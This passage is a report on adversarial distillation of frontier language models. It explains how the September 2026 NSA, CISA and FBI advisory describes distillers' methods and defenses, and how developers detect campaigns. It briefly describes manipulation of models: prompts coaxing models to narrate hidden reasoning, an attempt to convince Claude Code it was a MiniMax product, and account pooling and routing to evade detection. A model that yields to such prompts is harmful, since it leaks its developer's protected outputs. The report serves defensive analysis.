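# Defensive recommendations for AI developers in the September 2026 US advisory on distillation

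## What is distillation, and how are AI models copied through it?

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique at Google in 2015, when it was mainly used for image and speech recognition. It let them transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that cost less to run. Developers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, whose outputs are mostly text.

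Much distillation is ordinary engineering. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the major AI companies routinely distill their own best models. She gave the example of Gemini Flash, a fast, low-cost series that Google distills from its larger Gemini models. Academics use the technique too. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which presents a language model for statistics, generated its training pairs by querying a teacher model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. According to Toner, most people in the field regard such research as legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

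Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines illicit distillation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization. The more common term is adversarial distillation, and this report calls an organization that carries it out a distiller. As with Gemini Flash, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, but here the teacher belongs to another company, which has not consented and usually lets outsiders see only the text its model writes.

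On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory that accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation and recommended defenses to US developers. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that providers bill for.) The agencies add that the Chinese government was likely aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the activity. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack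 on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies place DeepSeek's distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it distilled include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

### Training on a teacher's text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its probabilities shift toward a chosen set of examples. In distillation, the examples come from another model, called the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts and stores each one with its response. At each position in a response, training then raises the probability that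 the student, the model being trained, gives to the token the teacher wrote.

The quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is for one pair

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the teacher's response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The term $p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the prompt and the response so far. The negative logarithm of this probability acts as a penalty, which is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

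Suppose a response has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the penalties are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 3.10. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the token the student thought unlikely, and training pushes hardest to make that token more likely. The sum covers only the response. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling proprietary models, explains that the procedure masks the prompt because the aim is to reproduce the teacher's answers, not the distiller's questions.

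Training on the teacher's responses makes the student imitate the teacher, rather than just memorize its answers, because it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. This measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the average, over responses that the teacher would write, of $\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$. The first term does not depend on the student, so training cannot change it. The rest, the average of $-\log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$, is the loss above averaged over the teacher's responses, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation and traces the method to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush. Each response that a distiller collects is a sample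 from the teacher's behavior, so more samples over more prompts give a better estimate of that behavior.

The formula contains neither the teacher's weights nor its probabilities. Text is enough, and text is what providers sell.

A company that distills its own model has an advantage because it can read the teacher's full probability distribution at each position and train the student to match it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when only text is available, this target is reduced to the single token the teacher happened to produce. If the teacher gave "large" a probability of 60 percent and "big" 30 percent, Google's engineers could pass both numbers to a student of their own, while an outsider would see only the word "large". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers the term "synthetic data" for today's practice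 because the 2015 technique in its strict form is not possible through an API that withholds the probabilities. Text also carries the teacher's style along with its decisions. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) separates a web agent's decisions, such as which element of a page to click, from its phrasing and tone. A small student has to learn both at once, and a frontier model's style is hard for it to predict.

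"Copied" is a loose term here, because the teacher's weights never leave the provider's servers. Toner, who puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, stresses that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. The distiller must start with a capable student model and have a training pipeline and the chips to run it, but distillation gives it a shortcut through some phases of development. For narrow purposes the shortcut can be very cheap. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defenses, cites early open projects such as Stanford Alpaca and Vicuna, and gives a cost of tens of dollars for a few thousand queries. How much distillation contributes to a frontier model is disputed.

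### What distillers collect

The simplest material is the teacher's final answers. They show the student what a good response to a given prompt looks like, including which code passes, how long an explanation should be, and when to call a tool. With agents, which are models that act through software over many steps, the record may be a long sequence of actions, so the student also learns the order in which to do things. But a final answer can leave out the reasoning behind it. If a question asks for the speed of a train that covers 150 kilometers in two and a half hours, the answer "60 km/h" gives the student only a few tokens to learn from and doesn't show the division that produced it.

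A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working on a problem, before its answer. When the trace is part of the training target $y$, the student is trained on each intermediate step, including the choice of method and any corrections. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls traces an especially rich signal, because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to conclude. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies likewise reason that traces teach method as well as facts. Providers commonly hide traces or show a summary instead, and distillers make an effort to obtain the originals.

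A distiller can also ask the teacher to grade another model's answers, often using a scoring rubric that the distiller supplies. The student writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning, a form of training driven by scores, makes the highly rated ones more likely. Engineers call a teacher used this way a reward model. The student learns to meet the teacher's standard of quality without having to train on the teacher's text.

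Grading by another model matters because reinforcement learning, which has become central to training the best models, runs mainly on text that the student itself generates. Interconnects notes that another model's answers cannot replace that text, but another model's scores can still guide the training. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude this way, though Interconnects thought it extremely unlikely that the grades fed a live training run, given how many accounts the requests came through. Grades also have a more modest use in quality control. Anthropic later described how Z.AI had Claude score and filter training data before any student was trained on it. Grades are awkward for defenders because a grade can be a single number, so a distiller may get a good deal of value from very little output.

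Answers and traces, by contrast, add up quickly. Take one million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each:

1,000,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000,000 tokens

At 2,000 tokens each, a million exchanges contain 2 billion tokens, so "millions of exchanges" and "billions of tokens" describe activity on the same scale. If a quarter of each exchange is the prompt, which is excluded from the training loss, 1.5 billion tokens remain to learn from. The fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. Real exchanges can also be much longer than 2,000 tokens, especially in agentic coding, where the same article assumes 10,000 to 25,000. The agencies' "billions" may well be too low. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, which would be about 300 billion tokens even at 2,000 per exchange.

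### How distillers reach the teacher

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a distiller there has to gain access indirectly. The routes differ in what the model's developer can see.

The most direct way to reach a model is through the developer's own API, using accounts that conceal who is behind them. The developer at least has the registration details, payment record, network addresses and full text of every request. Cloud platforms offer many of the same models, but the cloud company usually keeps the customer's account and billing records. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one interface; OpenRouter is a well-known legitimate example. To the developer, traffic from an aggregator can look like one very large customer. NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators automatically obscure the data that would identify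 the user.

Developers can also access a model for distillation through premium subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee. A heavy user can get far more tokens from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API, which charges per token. The agencies allege that Chinese companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers, which lowered the cost of their campaigns.

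Transfer stations are gray-market resellers that pass requests to US models and hide who sent them. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a transfer station as a server outside China that accepts a developer's request, forwards it as though it had originated there, and returns the response. This is technically close to what an aggregator does, but aggregators work under open agreements with the model companies, while transfer stations exist to get around those companies' restrictions. They often use accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Access can cost as little as a tenth of the official price.

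Most of the transfer station customers Qian describes are students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers who want a better coding assistant than they can legally buy. She objects to the picture of these stations as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories built for distillation. Her account fits MITRE D3FEND's entry *AI Service Proxies*, part of a public catalog of attack techniques, according to which mixed traffic from different accounts and clouds makes malicious activity hard to detect and block. A developer that shuts down a transfer station will therefore cut off many people who were not using it for distillation.

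*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of such services ("shadow APIs"), found evidence that some resellers also cheat their customers by serving a different model from the one they advertise. Qian cites one result in which what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored almost 84 percent. A distiller who buys from such a reseller may therefore be training on outputs from the wrong teacher model.

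The operator of a transfer station can keep every prompt and response that passes through its server. When Qian wrote, Chinese developers were saying that operators sold these logs as training data, but she could not verify that this happened systematically. Anthropic says in its September report that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that is not one of the agencies' six, trained on transcripts of Claude bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the replies for training. The prompts in all these collections came from real users doing real work, so their wording alone would give a developer little reason to suspect distillation.

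## What does the advisory ask AI developers to do?

NSA, CISA and FBI addressed their recommendations to US AI companies, which don't have to follow them. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. The three agencies more often use joint cybersecurity advisories to describe how a hacking group works and how network operators can keep it out. This advisory, numbered AA26-251A, is marked so that anyone can share it, which means distillers can read the recommended defenses too.

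Cloud platforms and API aggregators are also among the advisory's main audiences, according to *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. It also reports that the agencies announced no sanctions or export bans and did not publish the access logs behind their attributions.

The policy behind the advisory dates from April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Its formal name is National Science and Technology Memorandum 4, or NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios as saying that the campaigns use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts"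 to evade detection, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

Kratsios made four commitments, which Lokmat Times printed in full. The administration would tell US AI companies who was attempting large-scale distillation and how, help the private sector coordinate against it, develop best practices with industry, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. In June, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, he accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5.

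SecureWorld reads the September advisory as the technical companion to NSTM-4. Of the memorandum's promises, the advisory does the most to fulfill the one to share information, since the agencies name companies, models and methods. Its list of mitigations is a start on best practices. The agencies urge companies to coordinate but don't set up a body for it, and they impose no penalties. Within days of the memorandum, Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The Next Web expects more to follow because it thinks accusations tend to take this technical form shortly before governments discuss sanctions.

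### Three immediate actions

The agencies ask developers to first watch for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behavior. One warning sign is a new account that runs at maximum usage from its first day. The agencies also ask developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for distillation. Finally, they ask developers to compare their observations with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because a campaign spread over several of these companies can look harmless to each one.

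Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the underlying idea as treating a model's outputs as an "exfiltration surface", a place where valuable data can leave the company. Conventional security teams guard files on the company's own servers, but in distillation the data leaves through the answers the developer sells. The developer cannot stop selling answers without shutting down the business, so it has to decide what each customer can get.

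According to SecureWorld, developers could alter answers by making the reasoning shallower, using a different but still correct line of reasoning, or changing the style. They would not tell the account holder, but the agencies want them to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators of any change.

It is less clear how sure a developer should be before it alters a response. The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" distillation attempts, while Hsiao reports that the agencies intend the measure for "high-confidence" malicious requests. A developer that acts on suspicion will catch more distillers but also more ordinary heavy users. The Next Web objects that customers caught by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

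### Mitigations from ATLAS and NIST

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and mitigations for them. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agencies used it to sort the distillers' methods into stages, from acquiring infrastructure to exfiltrating data. The agencies also took mitigations from ATLAS. SecureWorld lists query limits, access controls, output obfuscation and red teaming, and other press accounts add telemetry logging, model hardening, ensembles and limits on released artifacts. ATLAS covers all kinds of AI systems, and some of these measures suit a spam filter or an image-recognition model better than a chat model.

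A query limit caps the number of requests or tokens that an account can use in a given time. The resulting student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, so an effective cap should do damage. But a spam filter gives away one label per query, whereas a chat model's answer of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 tokens to learn from. Distillers also spread their requests. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

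16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude all day could send that many in a few weeks. Some of the fraudulent accounts must have been far busier than average, and a cap would slow those. But a cap low enough to stop the typical fraudulent account would also stop many honest customers.

Access control for production models means using identity checks, payment checks and API keys to establish who someone is before letting them use the model. It can be applied to chat models with little change. A distiller can run thousands of fraudulent accounts only while accounts are easy to open. Access control is weakest for customers who come through a cloud platform or an aggregator, because another company does the checking.

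Telemetry logging means recording each prompt and response along with the account, time and network address. Nearly all detection depends on these records. A chat model's records are more sensitive than a spam filter's scores because people paste contracts and medical histories into chats. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer does not retain their prompts.

In red teaming, a developer's own staff or contractors play the attacker. To simulate a distillation attack, they might open accounts under false names, buy access from a transfer station and count how many answers they can collect before anyone notices. They could then train a small student model on those answers and measure what it learned. The results would be direct evidence of whether the developer's other defenses work.

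Output obfuscation changes most in the move to chat models. In its simplest form it means making numerical outputs less precise. Take a spam filter that counts the links in a message, $x_1$, and the words in capitals, $x_2$, and returns the probability $p$ that the message is spam. In a common design, called logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Anyone who learns the three numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ has copied the filter, and three queries are enough to learn them. The copier can calculate $b$ from the filter's answer to a message with no links or capitals, $w_1 + b$ from a message with one link and no capitals, and $w_2 + b$ from a message with one capitalized word and no links. If $b$ is −1, the filter returns 0.269 for the plain message, from which the copier calculates −1.00. If the filter rounds its answer to 0.3, the copier gets −0.85 instead and needs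 many more queries to find the true value. Rounding barely affects ordinary users, since they only want to know whether a message is spam.

A chat model answers in text, which can't be rounded like a number. Some APIs also offer token probabilities, which a developer can round or withhold, but distillers can train on the text alone. The closest equivalents are to show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the trace, or to alter the answer itself. Both can make the output less useful to legitimate users, because they came for the text.

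Model hardening originally meant training an image-recognition model on deliberately distorted pictures so that changing a few pixels would no longer make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Most distillation prompts are ordinary requests that contain no such trick, such as asking for help with a bug, and the developer has trained the model to answer them well. Hardening can help against the prompts that do try to deceive the model. According to SecureWorld, DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their hidden reasoning, and MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

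Ensembles, which help against distorted pictures, do little against copying. An ensemble is a group of models that answer together, for example by majority vote, and a distorted picture that fools one of them will often fail to fool the rest. But if a developer answered half of its requests with one strong model and half with another, a student trained on the answers would learn a blend of the two and lose little if both were good. Running several frontier models for each request would also multiply the developer's costs. Several classifiers working side by side could still be useful for detection, since a distiller would have to get past all of them.

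Limits on released artifacts apply to what a company publishes, such as weights, training data and code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep the weights of Claude, GPT and Gemini private. But the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. A distiller can run that model on its own machines, in which case OpenAI receives no requests and has nothing to limit, log or alter.

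According to press accounts, the advisory also includes measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST calls copying a model through queries "model extraction". Its countermeasures, much like those in ATLAS, include limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones, but NIST cautions that determined attackers with ample resources can get around them. Other defenses in the taxonomy address different problems. Differential privacy, for instance, adds random noise during training to keep a model from revealing individual training records, but a distiller wants the model's abilities and doesn't need those records.

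Finally, the agencies direct companies to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online fraud. IC3 advises victims to keep original records and to supply transaction details and the addresses, phone numbers and websites the criminals used. An AI company could easily do this for an account opened with a stolen card, but the form is less suited to reporting a pattern of similar prompts across thousands of accounts. IC3 analyzes the complaints and publishes alerts about new trends, which may help other companies later but do not interrupt a campaign in progress.

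### Four techniques outside the catalog

The agencies describe four more techniques that had no entry in ATLAS. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists them as exploiting premium subscriptions, routing requests centrally, automatically removing metadata, and optimizing quotas and costs. The recommended defenses fit some of these techniques much better than others.

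The agencies group the bulk buying of premium subscriptions with the evasion of regional restrictions. SecureWorld reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and used load-balancing software to spread requests evenly among them. Developers can detect a single account that a whole team shares around the clock by comparing its usage with its subscription. This works less well against a pool large enough to keep every account near normal levels, so developers then have to compare accounts with each other and look for shared payment details or matching hours of activity. Blocking by location is weak on its own because transfer stations disguise where requests come from.

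With central request routing, a distiller's engineers send all their requests to one internal system, which chooses the model, provider and account. Pogorelec reports that the choice depends on availability and remaining quota. If a developer bans one account, the system sends requests through another route, possibly to the same model. It can also change targets quickly; MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Intelligence sharing is the recommendation that addresses this technique most directly, because companies that compare records may discover that seemingly unrelated customers are part of a single campaign.

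Routing also helps explain why the agencies want altered answers kept secret. The routing system switches paths as soon as it receives an error message, but a slightly worse answer looks like any other. The alterations may not stay secret, however, since the agencies write that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures.

Distillers have automated the removal of metadata, the information that travels with a request, such as a user name or network address. This weakens logging because the developer never receives that information, though it still has the prompt, the time and the identity of the intermediary that forwarded the request. The developer could also require aggregators to attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, which would show, for example, that 10,000 requests came from the same customer without revealing a name. The three immediate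 actions do not include this requirement, so a developer would have to negotiate it.

Cost optimization means choosing among these paths by price as well as availability. No recommendation targets it directly, though most would raise the distiller's costs. If altered answers force a distiller to discard a quarter of what it collects, each usable answer costs a third more. That increase is modest for a distiller that pays a transfer station a tenth of the official price, since each usable answer would still cost only about 13 percent of the official price.

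### What the agencies left open

The agencies describe warning signs but set no thresholds. The closest they come, in SecureWorld's account, is describing volumes of thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". But a bank whose chatbot answers questions about lost cards could legitimately send thousands of queries on that topic in a day. Known campaigns also vary too much in size to suggest a cutoff. Google reported one of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, while Anthropic's February figure for three companies combined was 16 million.

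The agencies don't estimate the costs either. A developer would have to run classifiers over its traffic, pay people to review the doubtful cases and accept that some wrongly flagged customers will leave. It would bear all these costs itself, but its competitors would share the benefit if a Chinese rival ended up with a weaker model. A company that considers only its own revenue therefore has reason to spend less on defense than the agencies would like.

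The exception for researchers works only if developers can recognize them. Evaluators send large batches of prompts on a few topics, often through automated scripts, and a distillation campaign can look the same. A distiller could also pose as an evaluator, and a developer that believed this would tell the distiller what the agencies want hidden.

The recommendation to share intelligence has the largest gaps. The agencies want the exchange to include industry, the US government and allied nations, but SecureWorld points out that they do not say who should convene the companies or what legal protection the companies would have. A developer that passes customer data to a rival may break its own privacy promises, and competitors that agree on which customers to refuse may face antitrust complaints. Involving governments also raises the question of what each may do with the data.

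## How can a developer tell a distillation campaign from ordinary use?

The NSA, CISA and FBI set no thresholds, so each developer has to decide what counts as abnormal. It can run its records of direct customers' registrations, payments and requests through a classifier, an automated system that labels requests or accounts as permitted or suspect. But nearly every sign of distillation also appears in some honest customers' records.

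### What the warning signs measure

The agencies single out usage that is high for the subscription type, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput (the number of tokens an account uses in a given time) on the scale of a large business.

A flat monthly fee makes sense for a developer because most subscribers use much less than their allowance. A programmer who takes three minutes to read each answer and write the next prompt has time for only 160 exchanges in an eight-hour day. Ten people sharing the account could send 1,600 prompts, and a script could send more. A subscription that runs at its limit week after week is therefore worth investigating, although it may well belong to an enthusiast whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests in response to a single instruction.

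How quickly a new account's usage grows helps identify a distiller, because honest customers usually build up slowly. They try a few prompts, write some software and test it before sending real work through it. A distiller already has its collection software when it opens the account and expects the developer to ban the account eventually, so it has reason to start at full speed. It could imitate a slow start, but it would collect less data. For example, if an account lasts 30 days and climbs steadily to full usage over the first ten, it loses half its potential output in those ten days, or a sixth of its total. Some honest customers also start at full speed, such as a company that has just switched from another provider and only needs to point its existing software at a new model.

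High throughput is weak evidence of distillation if the customer is a bank that has signed a contract and explained that it wants to process loan documents. The same throughput is more suspicious from a personal subscription, or from a start-up that can't be found online, because it has no such explanation.

The timing and location of requests can also suggest that an account is shared. One person has to sleep, so requests at every hour of the day point to a group or a machine. One person also couldn't travel between five cities in an hour, so requests from that many suggest several users. Neither sign is conclusive, since one person may run a coding agent overnight or use a VPN, which sends traffic through another server and can make a user in Berlin appear to be in Chicago. Both signs are almost useless on a business account, where many employees may use the same login or API key.

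SecureWorld adds two signs from the body of the advisory: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and frequent switching between models. Anyone who wants thousands of accounts has to create them with a script, and scripts tend to produce names and email addresses that follow a pattern. Payment cards and phone numbers cost money, so it is tempting to reuse them. The switching probably comes from the central routing systems described earlier, but programmers also switch often when they are comparing models before choosing one.

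Accounts with similar registration details mostly belong to people committing more ordinary abuse than distillation. Stripe, the payment company, linked more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people with multiple accounts, in a May 2026 disclosure quoted by sysdesign-wiki's *Multi-account abuse*, a reference page for software engineers. These people typically want to collect a free trial or promotional credit more than once, or to spread purchases on stolen cards so that no single account looks suspicious. Like distillers, they reuse cards and invent email addresses.

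### Why developers link accounts together

A single prompt usually reveals even less than a single account. Anthropic's February 2026 post gives an example, modeled on prompts the company had seen many times, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights from real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultant might write this, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company looks for large volumes of prompts in a few subject areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that would be especially valuable for training a model.

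Someone who examines the accounts one at a time can't see any of this. If 300 accounts each send 100 versions of the prompt, the total is 30,000, but each account looks like a small customer reusing a template.

To find a campaign, a developer can link accounts that have something unusual in common, such as a payment card, a device or a long and distinctive set of instructions. The rarer the shared feature, the stronger the evidence that the accounts are connected. Two accounts that use one card almost certainly have some connection, while two accounts at the same university network address may belong to students who have never met. A group of linked accounts is a possible campaign, and an analyst can then read a sample of the group's prompts together. If the developer counts a popular VPN's address as a link, the group will include thousands of strangers, and one distiller among them will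 make all the others look suspicious.

Distillers create some of the links between their accounts by trying to hide. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing. Evenly spread traffic is suspicious because human use is uneven. A hundred honest programmers might each send anywhere from 5 to 500 requests in a day. If a hundred accounts each send between 195 and 205, software is probably distributing the work among them. The distiller could add random variation, but would then underuse some accounts and push others closer to their limits.

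Linking accounts shows that they have a common operator, but not what the operator's customers are doing. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking all of these accounts would have revealed only a reseller. Most of its customers might be students and hobbyists like those Qian found among the customers of transfer stations, so the developer would still have to pick out the distiller's requests by their content. It could close the accounts without doing so, because false registration is reason enough, but it would need more evidence to name the company behind the distillation requests.

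### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

The most detailed public account of such an investigation is still the one Anthropic published on February 23, 2026, which is also the source of the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

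| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Evidence particular to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against a rubric; inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
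| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The campaigns differ in size by a factor of almost 90. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. A detector based only on volume would have found MiniMax long before DeepSeek, and might have missed DeepSeek altogether. The coordination between DeepSeek's accounts revealed its campaign.

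Activity per account also varied. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so fewer than a thousand, which means they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. The other two companies made about 13 million exchanges through at least 23,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 600 each. Moonshot's activity was still hard to recognize as one operation, because it used different types of account on several access routes and the records did not match neatly.

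The evidence for Anthropic's attributions varies in strength. Metadata that matches a company's senior staff is hard to explain unless the company was involved, because an employee using Claude privately against the rules would not need hundreds of fraudulent accounts. A match with a product roadmap is weaker evidence, since many companies are working on coding models at any given time, and Anthropic sensibly uses it only to confirm what it had concluded on other grounds. Corroboration from partners is valuable because they keep their own records, but Anthropic does not specify which of the three cases it applies to. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Fox News that the company had "high confidence" in its findings. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but its post describes the evidence without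 reproducing it, so readers have to take much of it on trust. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the agencies' similar accusations in September had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The post also shows that Anthropic was already doing much of what the agencies advise on detection by February. It was comparing payment methods, timing and network addresses across accounts. It had built several classifiers, including one for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, along with "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts. It was also sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. Stripe's figures from May show that payment companies were also tracing multiple accounts to the same people before the advisory came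 out.

The agencies list two signs that Anthropic does not mention in its February post: the ratio of usage to subscription, and maximum usage from the first day. Anthropic may have used both anyway, since any company that sells flat-rate plans has a reason to watch for customers who cost more than they pay. Both signs are also consistent with the bulk purchase of premium subscriptions, which the agencies stress and Anthropic does not discuss in its post.

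Some of the agencies' evidence comes from Anthropic. The advisory says that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic's post had reported six months earlier. The agencies also cite industry disclosures for the size of the proxy networks. Where the two accounts agree on such points, one is probably repeating the other, so the agreement adds little support.

### Google, OpenAI and xAI

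Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Google published evidence of distillation in the same month as Anthropic. The best-known figure from Google's reporting is the campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini that Lawfare cited, which is smaller than even DeepSeek's campaign against Claude. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 200 million, about 1 percent of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. A campaign of that size could still help a student model with one narrow skill, and a developer that can spot it has a detector that responds to more than volume. Toner told the Senate that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had concluded that the activity broke its terms of service.

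OpenAI has published more about enforcement. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July, so the operators were at work for at most about twelve weeks, and OpenAI may have stopped them well before publication. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that it offered no hard evidence for this. Anthropic did say what kind of match it had found.

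OpenAI followed on November 20 with a broader report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. This makes sense because a single request reveals little. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI bans thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts in a week, and the rate rose noticeably in the summer. OpenAI removes whole networks at once, so a distiller that exposes one account can lose all the accounts connected to it.

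These large numbers are hard to interpret. A ban total of 10,000 could mean that OpenAI permanently removed 10,000 accounts, or that it removed 2,000 accounts and then four rounds of replacements. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because it has seen them replace banned accounts. Removing a whole network at once at least forces the operator to rebuild everything together, with new cards and new addresses, whereas banning accounts one by one lets the operator replace each from stock.

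How quickly a developer bans distillers is more informative than how many accounts it bans. An account that sends 500 requests a day will have collected 1,000 answers if the developer closes it after two days and 15,000 if it takes a month. OpenAI says it aims for distillers to get less material, more slowly and at greater cost, and the number of answers collected before a ban would measure this directly. Neither OpenAI's weekly totals nor Anthropic's February figures include it. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and considers this early. But it also attributes over 13 million exchanges to that campaign, so MiniMax had still collected a lot of training data.

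The agencies list xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled and its Grok Code Fast-1 among Moonshot's targets. Somebody must have evidence of this, but xAI is missing from both Toner's list and Wildeford and Bearman's list of companies that had made disclosures by spring 2026. xAI has also distilled OpenAI's models, which emerged during the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A US competitor can open an account under its own name and pay with its own card, so most of the signs in the advisory, which concern disguised access, would not reveal that it was distilling.

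### Why most flags can be wrong

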